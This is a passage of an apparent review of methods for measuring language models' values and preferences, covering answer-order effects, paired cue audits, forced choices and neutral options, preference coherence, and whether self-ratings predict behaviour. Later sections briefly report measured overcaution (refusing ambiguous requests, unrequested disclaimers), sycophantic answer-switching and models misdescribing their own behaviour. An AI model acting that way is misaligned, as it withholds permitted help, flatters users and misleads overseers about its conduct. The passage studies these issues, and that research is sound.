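| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instruction to assign blame | 55.0% |

The last figure needs caution because GPT-4.1-mini had to classify free-form advice under one of five verdicts. When two people classified a sample of the advice, they agreed on only 66% of it, so some of the apparent changes may be classification errors. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, and that result does not have this problem.

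Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of small edits as noise because, on average, the models failed to give the same verdict three times running in 8.3% of cases. But that figure isn't comparable with the rate at which edits change a verdict. If one of three answers differs, the other two still match the majority, so a single new answer would typically change the verdict less than 8.3% of the time. DeepSeek V3, for example, changed its verdict after 8.2% of small edits, which is below its supposed noise level of 13.4%, yet editing a story is unlikely to make a model more consistent. Small edits may therefore have a real, modest effect. The other changes in the table are too large for this problem to affect the conclusion.

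### Pushing in both directions

A sentence that favours one option can also influence a model's choice. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked each question with no cue, with a cue for one option and with a matching cue for the other. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B on choices about which group of people to save from death, on a benchmark of social stereotypes and on *DailyDilemmas*. The cues included a user's preference, a supposed survey and three example answers.

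The cues shifted choices by 15.0, 17.7 and 12.3 points on average in the three tests. Repeating the questions without cues moved the rates by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so chance can't explain the shifts.

A small trial with GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, shows why it helps to test cues in pairs. The model had to decide whether to treat patients arriving by private ambulance or patients arriving on foot from a bus station first. Without a cue, it chose the patients on foot 47% of the time. This rose to 81% when the prompt said that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat them first, and to 88% when it said that the chief preferred the ambulance patients. With only the first cue, the increase would have looked like deference to authority.

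The arithmetic that separated content from position also works here. In log-odds, the first cue moved the choice towards the patients on foot by 1.57 and the second by 2.11. The average, 1.84, is the effect common to both cues, and half the difference, −0.27, is the effect of whom the chief preferred. GPT-5.2 was reacting mainly to something both prompts contained, perhaps the suggestion of favouritism, and slightly against the chief's preference. A researcher who tested only the first cue would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.2 was following that preference.

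Some models also look neutral without a cue but respond more strongly to cues in one direction than in the other. Among cases with no detectable initial preference, this happened in 44% of the life-saving choices and 39% of the stereotype questions. Cues backfired in 17.7% of the statistically significant effects for life-saving choices and 10.5% for stereotype questions, but in only 0.2% for *DailyDilemmas*, where the cues appealed to a value instead of naming a group. Findings about backfiring in one test may therefore not hold in another.

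The way a question was put still affected the models' answers when they reasoned. In the life-saving choices, reasoning weakened the effect of social pressure, such as emotional appeals, by 65% on average, but more than tripled the effect of example answers. The models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they should follow. Following the examples could be appropriate in ordinary use, where they usually show what the user wants, so a large shift in answers isn't always a fault.

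### Short answers and long ones

Most of these tests require a letter or a number as the answer, whereas people often ask chatbots for longer advice. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values implied by short and long answers from small models in the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo families, before and after post-training.

For the short answers, each model chose between the two actions in a *DailyDilemmas* question. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and rated the values with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players in team games. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier got higher scores. If honesty first appeared in the second of ten arguments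 in one answer and the sixth of ten in another, its positions would be 0.2 and 0.6, for an average of 0.4.

The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, though post-training modestly improved the agreement. Even among long answers, those with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with those with 5.

The short and long answers were scored differently, so the weak correlation doesn't show that length alone changes a model's values. One method infers values from decisions and the other from the order of arguments, and a model might put its clearest argument first rather than the one it gives the most weight. Scores for 301 values are also likely to be noisy, which would lower any correlation. Using one scoring method for both lengths would give a fairer comparison. Still, the result gives little support for using scores from these models' short answers to predict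 which values they will emphasise in longer ones.

### Designing a test around these effects

Researchers should ask every question with the answer options in both orders and publish the two results separately, along with the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter both times. Won and colleagues recommend comparing that share with the level expected by chance before interpreting an average near 50%. Varying the labels independently of position would show whether the model is following the label or the position.

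Asking a question in several wordings gives a better estimate of a model's average behaviour than repeating one wording many times. Suppose a model chooses X 65% of the time on average, but the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a researcher collects 100 answers to one wording, the sampling error is about 5 points, but the total error is about 16 points once the variation between wordings is included. With 20 answers to each of five wordings, the total error falls to about 8 points. Researchers still need repeated samples to measure how much the model's answers vary when the wording stays the same, and they should report this separately from the variation between wordings.

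To measure the effect of a cue, researchers also need to test a matching cue in the other direction and an unchanged repeat of the original question. They should record the exact model version, the software used to access it, the system prompt if visible, and whether reasoning was on. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, as many social scientists do, because having so many possible formats makes it easy to select a striking result. If the model will give people written advice, the test should include some, scored in the same way as the short answers.

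## What does a forced choice hide?

Asking a question in both orders and in several wordings makes a forced choice more reliable, but the answer still leaves out a lot. Suppose a user wants to give $1,000 to either a food bank (A) or an animal shelter (B), and the model, which may reply only with a letter, replies "A". The model might prefer the food bank strongly or only very slightly. It might be indifferent and have picked a letter because it had to. The best choice might also depend on facts missing from the prompt, such as which charity is short of money this year. If the model could have answered freely, it might have refused to choose for the user.

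Repeating the question only partly separates these cases. At temperature 0, a model answers "A" every time whether its probability of A is 51% or 99%. At higher temperatures, the share of "A" answers distinguishes a strong preference from a weak one, but an even split could mean that the model is indifferent or that it judges the answer to depend on missing facts.

Follow-up questions are better at showing whether a model is indifferent, has a preference or needs more information. Suppose a sponsor adds $20 to any gift to the shelter. An indifferent model should then choose the shelter, and one that slightly preferred the food bank might too, but one that strongly preferred the food bank should not. If the best choice depends on the charities' finances, the extra $20 would do little to settle it, but a sentence about those finances could.

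### Indifference without a coin toss

When an indifferent model has to choose, it may go by position, as Mazeika and colleagues suggested, or by some other detail in the prompt, rather than choosing at random. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested this with simulated users. They described a user to five open models, including Gemma-2-27B and Qwen3-32B, as either liking or avoiding risk, with no preference between vivid and muted colours. The models then chose a phone case for the user, in vivid tangerine or muted pewter.

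A user with no colour preference need not pick each case half the time, but the user's attitude to risk should not affect the choice. Yet changing a supposedly unrelated trait shifted the choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of the 477 test settings, depending on the model. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference, this happened in at most 3.6% of settings. The models had usually understood the prompt, because they could correctly report that the user had no preference.

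These results show that a forced choice can produce a consistent pattern even when the prompt says there is no preference. They describe how models portray users, so they don't show how a model behaves when it has no preference of its own. Adding an "indifferent" option didn't reliably remove the unwanted shifts, which remained large in some cases. In OLMo-2-32B, the extra option also reduced the intended effect of the risk description to 13–29% of its usual size.

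### The case for and against forcing

The arguments about forcing models to choose go back to an older dispute over political questionnaires. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts designed to force an answer.

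In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without requiring them to choose one of the four answers. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model, Mistral 7B v0.1, gave one only 76% of the time. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, typically a phrase such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Arguments for both sides appeared in 63 of the 100 and arguments for one side in 22, while only six were refusals to answer.

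Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model chooses a side only when pressed, its choice is poor evidence about the model. In their tests, the Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to choose, but not when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any of the prompts. Results from forced answers alone may therefore describe only the models that complied.

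Models could also reverse their answers when forced to choose in a different format. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write a blog post or opinion piece with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement. A tendency to agree with statements in a multiple-choice test would explain this one-way pattern more simply than a change in political outlook.

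Researchers still have good reasons to force a choice. A test can't produce a score without valid answers, and models that all hedge can't be compared. In one pilot test of altruism, for example, every model chose the balanced option when it was available. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed answers lose the richness of open ones, but defends them as a consistent and tractable way to compare models on a large scale. Users often need a decision too, such as when a shopping agent has to choose which product to buy.

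A disclaimer also doesn't show that a model is neutral. Of the 100 invalid answers, 95 disclaimed an opinion and 22 argued for one side, so at least 17 did both. A researcher who counted those answers as neutral would miss the influence on readers that makes political bias worth studying.

Later studies suggest that forcing a choice sometimes makes little difference. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examined which kinds of source 13 models trust when two sources conflict. When "Can't be answered" was added as a third option, 11 of the models ranked the sources exactly as they had without it. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that adding a neutral option to tests of social bias rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than five percentage points. It also warns that how often a model abstains is an unreliable sign of how biased it is.

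Models may also fail to choose a neutral option when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models selection problems with "none of the above" among the answers. When no solution existed, GPT-5.2 chose that answer 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 3%. No model chose it when a solution existed. A model that passes over the neutral option may therefore have no reason to prefer the answer it picks.

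### A neutral option in one test or both

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show that where a neutral option appears can determine whether a model's stated values seem to match its choices. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, using a method from Chiu and colleagues (2025).

To measure stated preferences, each model picked which of two values should take priority in general. To measure revealed preferences, it chose between two actions in 3,000 hypothetical dilemmas, many of which cast it as an AI system with some responsibility, such as monitoring a clinical trial. As in *DailyDilemmas*, each choice counted for or against the values behind the two actions. The stated and revealed preferences each gave a ranking of the 16 values for each model. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings, with 1 for identical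 rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite ones.

Mahajan and colleagues then added two answers, "equal" and "depends". When the questions were abstract, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A neutral answer is sensible when the question is, for example, whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, and the forced version had hidden such answers completely. The models differed more in the dilemmas. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly chose an action, while versions of Mistral-3-8B gave a neutral answer almost every time.

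| Where the model could answer neutrally | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings | Relation of that correlation to the model's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B | −0.20 |
| Stated values only | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B | 0.58 |
| Stated values and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

The last column covers the 16 models with a published capability score. Among these, the more capable models appear to act more consistently with their stated values under the middle design, but not under either of the other designs.

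Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise in the middle row to neutral answers filtering out weak preferences, so that the remaining ranking reflects the strong ones. That is plausible, but the wording of the stated questions seems to have changed as well. The original questions asked, for example, which of two values is more important to uphold, while the new ones asked which should take priority when the two conflict. The new wording is closer to what the dilemmas test, which might account for some of the rise.

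### What happens to the neutral answers?

Mahajan and colleagues left the answers "equal" and "depends" out of both rankings, because keeping them would have produced many ties. Leaving them out can change which value comes first.

Suppose a model compares truthfulness with other values 150 times. It favours truthfulness 90 times, favours the other value 10 times and is neutral 50 times. In another 150 comparisons, between privacy and other values, it favours privacy twice and is neutral 148 times. Without the neutral answers, privacy wins 100% of its comparisons and truthfulness wins 90%, so privacy ranks higher. If each neutral answer counts as half a win, truthfulness ranks higher, with 77% to privacy's 51%.

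Dropping neutral answers can also leave very little data. The stated questions covered 120 pairs of values in both orders and five wordings, for a total of 1,200 answers. If a model was neutral 95% of the time, only 60 answers would remain to rank 16 values, or one for every two pairs. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time from their correlations, but a model just below that limit could still be included with a ranking based on about 12 answers.

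The low correlations in the bottom row therefore don't show that models contradict themselves. A model that answers "depends" both in the abstract and in the dilemmas is consistent, because both times it declined to put one value above another in general. The correlation doesn't measure that agreement because it uses only the few answers in which the model took a side. Reporting the share of each kind of neutral answer alongside the ranking would preserve this information. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should model neutrality instead of discarding it.

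Refusals should be treated separately from "equal" answers, because "equal" is a judgement about the options, while a refusal may reflect only a rule about the topic. Leaving refusals out of a score also hides how often the model declined to choose, as could happen with the charity scores in *Story Imprinting*.

### Three charities in a circle

Another check on a set of forced choices is whether they fit a single ranking. Suppose a library joins the list of charities, and the model chooses the food bank over the shelter, the shelter over the library, and the library over the food bank. No ranking fits these answers, because whichever charity comes first has lost to one of the others. The choices violate transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z.

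Forcing a choice can create such a cycle by itself. Three choices, each between two options, can come out in eight ways, and two of the eight are cycles, so a model that chose at random each time would produce a cycle in a quarter of cases. If it could have answered "equal" all three times, its answers would have been consistent. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence of incoherent preferences, and researchers need repeated choices to tell a stable cycle from an accident.

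Monotonicity, a related rule, requires that improving an option never makes it less likely to be chosen. Suppose the model prefers the food bank to the library, and the food bank then starts offering fresh vegetables at no extra cost. If the model now picks the library but still ranks the improved food bank above the old one, its preferences form another cycle: improved food bank over old food bank, old food bank over library, and library over improved food bank.

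Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that large models have coherent values. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study, on subjects such as personal finances and human well-being, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. The versions differed in quality or severity, not in the number of items. GPT-5.5 then checked that the original and its six variants were in the right order.

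The tested models compared each of an outcome's seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. Against the same unrelated outcome, a better version should never win less often than a worse one. A series of 10%, 20%, 40%, 55%, 50%, 80% and 90% would fail, because the fifth version won less often than the fourth. With 100 outcomes and 30 comparisons for each, there were 3,000 such series per model. Across 16 model set-ups, an average of 59.5% of the series passed.

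| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply increase with model size, since GPT-5.4 mini was more coherent than the full model. They also conclude that reasoning matters more than size. Reasoning clearly helped the GPT-5.4 models, but it made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and GLM did worse with it.

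When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so confusion about which version was better is unlikely to explain the failures. They usually chose the fifth version over the fourth, yet sometimes chose the fifth less often than the fourth when each was paired with the same alternative.

The pass rate is harsh in one respect, because even a tiny dip from one version to the next counts as a failure. If a model's true chance of choosing each version rose steadily from 20% to 80%, random variation in 20 independent answers per version would make it fail about four times in five. Ajayi and colleagues used temperature 0 and report that most answers were decisive, so this variation was probably much smaller, but one different answer out of 20 can still produce a dip.

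The measure is lenient because a flat series passes. If a model always answered "A", every version would win 50% of the time and the model would get a perfect score without considering the content. This may have helped Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate even though its average win rate hardly changed as the outcomes improved. With reasoning on, only 58% of its series showed a statistically detectable trend, the lowest share of any set-up. Some of those flat series may come from firm preferences that no improvement in the outcome could overturn. Even so, a high pass rate alone doesn't establish that a model responds to how good an outcome is.

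The study also fitted a formula to 80% of each model's choices and found that a version's quality usually helped to predict the other 20%. As with changes of wording, the evidence is much better for broad preferences than for precise utilities or close choices.

### Two ways to ask for a price

Asking a model to price options, instead of only picking one, seems to show how strong a preference is. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether such prices agree with each other. The six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, read a description of what a user wanted and estimated that user's preferences over flights, apartments or hotel rooms.

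In one kind of question, the model estimated the most the user would pay for a single item. In the other, it was given two offers with their prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change for the user to find them equally attractive. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $200 for room X and $260 for room Y, and the rooms cost $150 and $180. X would leave the user $50 better off and Y $80 better off, so when the model compares the offers directly, it should answer that Y's price could rise by about $30. If it answers that Y's price would have to fall by $10, the two methods lead to different recommendations.

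Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. The two methods disagreed by more than chance could readily explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Outright reversals were rarer, occurring in one to six of each model's 48 comparisons. They also looked for the item values that best fitted all the answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

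Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant disagreements and also the largest error for hotels, probably because its answers varied more between repetitions. This variation makes disagreements harder to detect, so a low count of significant disagreements can result from either noise or consistency.

The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the results don't measure what the models prefer for themselves. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and people often give inconsistent prices too. For preference tests, the results show only that a model can usually favour the same option under both methods and still give inconsistent dollar amounts. A price from one type of question is therefore weak evidence of how strong a preference is until a second type produces a similar figure.

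### One ranking or several

Inconsistent choices may also come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings each time, with equal probability:

- food bank, shelter, library
- shelter, library, food bank
- library, food bank, shelter

The food bank is above the shelter in the first and third rankings, so the model picks it over the shelter two-thirds of the time. The model also picks the shelter over the library and the library over the food bank, each two-thirds of the time. These totals form a cycle even though every ranking is transitive. The same can happen when a group of people vote.

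Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such mixtures in seven open models, including GPT-OSS 20B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model made every possible comparison among 50 items on four subjects: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, the order and the labels.

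They first tested whether a single ranking with random errors could explain the answers. If the errors are equally large for every item, a model that picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time should pick X over Z at least 70% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

A single ranking could still produce this result if some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, which the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used allows. Suppose X has a utility of 1 and Y of 0.5, both with almost no noise, while Z averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The model would then choose X over Y nearly always but X over Z only 69% of the time, which breaks the rule without any cycle. A stable cycle is stronger evidence against a single ranking, because even this more flexible formula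 can't produce one. GPT-OSS 20B seemed to show such a cycle. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. They also allowed for a chance that the model picks at random, because models that are reluctant to choose sometimes write that they are picking at random. The mixture generally predicted comparisons not used in the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. It did much better for the sacrifice dilemmas and half-lives, but little or no better for jokes and cities.

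For the sacrifice dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The pooled choices of many people in the original experiment gave 2.6. DeepSeek's figure is less reliable than it looks because it is close to the maximum of five, and the method was less accurate on artificial data with that many rankings.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that models have several rankings of moral dilemmas because they learned several systems of value from people who disagree. But four of the seven models also had several rankings of cities by population, which is a matter of fact rather than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. The method would produce several rankings whether a model had learned conflicting moral views or was confused about a few items, so the explanation based on values needs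 independent support.

A mixture of rankings can also look like a single weak preference. A model that chooses the food bank 60% of the time could prefer it weakly in every conversation, or it could strongly prefer the food bank in six conversations out of ten and the shelter just as strongly in the other four. A small bonus would easily reverse the choice only in the first case. A single model may also have one ranking for some subjects and several for others, since it took only one ranking to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the sacrifice dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

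## Do models' descriptions of themselves predict what they do?

Running a questionnaire takes far less work than collecting and rating a model's choices, advice and conversations. If self-ratings predicted behaviour, a developer could use them to find out early how cautious or generous a new model is. But even in people, personality predicts individual actions only modestly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. At that level, someone who scores above the median on the trait is above the median on the behaviour about 56% of the time.

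Traits predict averages over many actions better than single actions, because the peculiarities of each occasion partly cancel out. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.20 with each of 20 actions, and the actions correlate with one another at 0.10. The trait's correlation with the average of all 20 is then about 0.53. A model's self-ratings could therefore be as informative as a person's and still predict almost nothing in a test with one task.

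### Self-ratings before and after post-training

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first compared six small models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families with their post-trained versions. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (the ability to control impulses and work towards goals). It answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

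The post-trained versions rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their ratings also varied less between runs on every trait except agreeableness. In these versions, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell with neuroticism. Before post-training, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were clearly related to self-regulation.

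Han and colleagues interpret these results as a more coherent, human-like profile. A tendency to give socially desirable answers would produce much the same profile, because every trait correlated with self-regulation in the direction people admire. This includes extraversion, although studies of people have found mixed results on its link with self-regulation.

### Cards, stereotypes, confidence and deference

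Han and colleagues then tested whether the self-ratings predicted behaviour. They used the six small post-trained models and six larger ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B.

They measured risk-taking with the Columbia Card Task. The model is told that 32 cards lie face down, how many are good and bad, and what each kind is worth. Each good card adds points, and a bad card takes points away and ends the game. The model has to state in advance how many cards it will turn over, and a higher number counts as more risk.

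Suppose there is one bad card, which costs 250 points, and each good card is worth 10. After k good cards, 32 − k cards remain, so turning over another is worth

[(31 − k) × 10 − 250] / (32 − k)

points on average. This is positive until k reaches 6, so a player who wants the highest average score should stop there. If each good card were worth 30 points, the best number would be 23. The prompt told the models to maximise their points and to reply with only a number. A model that turned over 15 cards in the first version might like risk, or might have failed to work out the answer.

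The other three tasks produced four more measures:

- Stereotyping: the model sorts words such as "peace" and "violence" under two social groups, and the score reflects how far it links one group with the good words.
- Honesty: the model answers a factual question, states its confidence from 0 to 10, then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. One measure compares the first rating with the model's accuracy, and the other compares the two ratings.
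- Sycophancy: the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then hears that the user favours the opposite answer. The score is how often it switches.

For each model and task, Han and colleagues estimated whether a higher self-rating on a trait went with more or less of the behaviour, then checked whether the direction matched findings about people. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks, and conscientious people fewer. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

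The 24% is well above the 5% that would reach significance by chance if self-ratings and behaviour were unrelated and the tests were sound. The two may therefore be related, but whatever relations exist don't follow the human pattern, so it is unsafe to read a model's agreeableness score as one would a person's.

Qwen3-235B was the exception, with 82% of its associations in the human direction, or 23 out of 28, counting the pairs of traits and measures for which human research gives a clear expectation. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but their confidence intervals included 50%, the level expected by chance. Chance would very rarely produce 23 out of 28 if the results were independent, but they are not, because the traits tend to rise and fall together. Qwen3-235B's score was also the highest among 12 models. The result is a good reason to test Qwen3-235B again, but only weak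 evidence that large models describe themselves accurately.

Han and colleagues' method of testing individual models also limited what they could find. Each model's self-ratings varied only with the temperature, the system prompt and chance. If a model always rated its agreeableness at 4.2 and always switched its answer in 30% of dilemmas, there would be no variation to correlate, even if its self-description was accurate.

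### Changing the description without changing the behaviour

Han and colleagues also gave the models persona prompts, written in three styles, to make them more agreeable or more self-regulated. They checked how well they could tell from a score whether a model had the persona. With one style, each one-standard-deviation increase in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95). The same increase in sycophancy changed those odds by only 3%, which was not significant.

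The coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three styles. The highest coefficient was highly significant and meant that a one-standard-deviation increase in sycophancy raised the odds by 38%. So at least one style of agreeable persona affected sycophancy, though far less than it affected the self-rating. The self-regulation persona had no significant effect on the card task in any style.

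Personas can change behaviour. A single word in the prompt more than halved the share that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away in the dictator game. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, found a large effect and a small one in the ultimatum game. They gave 17 open models descriptions of increasing selfishness, based on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure. The lowest level began "You rarely act in ways that harm others", and the highest described someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests.

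As proposers, the models could split €40 evenly or keep €32. They split it evenly 91% of the time at the lowest level of selfishness and 17% at the highest. Among people grouped by their questionnaire scores, the corresponding figures were 90% and 34%. As responders, the models could accept €8 or leave both players with nothing. They accepted 69% of the time at the lowest level, 92% in the middle and 75% at the highest. Their written reasons changed much more steadily, and the share containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% at the lowest level to 9% at the highest.

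Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the descriptions changed what the responders wrote but not how they chose. However, some models' choices did change in ways the averages don't show. Five of the 17 models accepted every offer, but among the rest, a more selfish description made some accept more often and others less often. These differences between models accounted for 26% of the variation in responders' choices, while the description's average effect accounted for only 4%.

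It is also unclear what the responders should have done. The paper's introduction reports that more selfish people accept unfair offers more readily, but its analysis of the human data finds that they reject such offers more often. A selfish player has a good reason to take €8 over nothing, and so does a forgiving one, so they can make the same choice for different reasons without contradiction.

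### Can a self-rating be subtracted from a choice rate?

In Andric's study, the self-ratings and the choices both concerned altruism. Every model had always chosen the "Balanced" option in a pilot, so Andric wrote 17 scenarios with only a selfish and an altruistic option. The choices included keeping or donating $100, spending a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move, and waiting for help or swimming out to a drowning stranger.

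The 24 models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time on average, from 48% for Mistral Nemo to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5%. Andric calls the difference of 11.9 percentage points a "calibration gap" and describes the 18 models with gaps above five points as overconfident.

The two percentages measure different things, because the 77.5% is only a position on a seven-point scale. A model that answers 6 to "I help others" is 83% of the way up that scale, but its answer is not a prediction that it will make the altruistic choice 83% of the time.

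The choice rate also depends on how demanding the scenarios are. Two scenarios make up 11.8% of the score, so replacing two that the models always answered selfishly with two that they always answered generously would almost close the gap. The self-ratings would then seem accurate, although neither they nor the models had changed. Andric recommends that future tests ask models to predict their own behaviour, which would put both figures on the same scale. For example, a model could estimate how many of the 17 altruistic options it would choose.

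A correlation avoids this problem because it compares the models' rankings on the two measures. The correlation was 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66. With 24 models, it would have had to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant. It is higher than the 0.20 typical of traits and single acts in people, but an average over 17 scenarios should be easier to predict than a single act. The study therefore can't establish whether models that call themselves altruistic choose more altruistically.

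To discourage hedging, the scenarios also told the model that it was advising a friend, and Andric acknowledges that this changes what the test measures. Someone else would have to make the sacrifice if the model gave a generous answer, as in STAR, which found only a weak link between models' self-ratings and their advice. A person might risk drowning to save a stranger but advise a friend not to.

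### A questionnaire written for models

Questionnaires written for humans might fail because their items cover the wrong behaviour. A chatbot has no office to keep tidy, but it can refuse reasonable requests or add unwanted disclaimers. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about such behaviour and gave each one to 25 models 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 Likert items produced five groups, and 100 of the items fitted well enough to keep.

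To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies, giving a median of 37 ratings per model. Each of three language models also rated every reply except those from its own developer's models. The table gives the reliability of the self-ratings (Cronbach's alpha) and the correlations across the 25 models.

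| Factor | What a high score means | Reliability of self-ratings | Self-ratings and human ratings | Human and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
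| Verbosity | Adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between models' self-ratings and human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Guardedness is the most informative factor, because people rated it more consistently than any other and largely agreed with the model judges. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated its guardedness slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated its guardedness nearly two standard deviations above average.

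Verbosity is a partial exception. The models' self-ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.40, which is fairly high because noise in people's ratings capped the observable correlation at about 0.55. But the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and the self-ratings barely correlated with the number of words the models wrote (0.12). If the self-ratings do reflect some aspect of verbosity, it is more likely to be how often the models add unrequested material than how long their answers are.

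This study makes it harder to blame the human questionnaires alone. Its main weakness is that only four of the 20 requests were designed to bring out each factor, and a request that no model would refuse provides little information about guardedness. The average correlation stayed at about zero (0.01) when only the four relevant requests were used, but that estimate is imprecise because it is based on so few replies.

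### Why a reliable score may not predict

The models gave nearly the same scores when they repeated the questionnaire, but a model can describe itself consistently even if the description has little to do with its behaviour.

Suppose 90% of the variance in models' guardedness scores comes from how each model has learned to describe itself, 5% from how cautious it actually is, and 5% from chance, and that these sources are independent. The first two are the same every time a model takes the test, so the reliability is 0.95. The scores' correlation with actual caution is √0.05, or about 0.22. More items or repetitions would reduce the variance due to chance, but not the variance due to learned self-description.

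Post-training is a plausible cause of this split. It might teach many models to describe themselves as careful and helpful while separately affecting how often they refuse requests, through examples of requests and replies. Contreras proposes a similar explanation but didn't test it by varying the training.

Even the self-descriptions were consistent only within a single question format. Besides the Likert items, the questionnaire had 60 items that each described a situation and offered four responses. Both formats covered the same 12 types of behaviour, but a model's ranking on one was unrelated to its ranking on the other, with an average correlation of −0.07.

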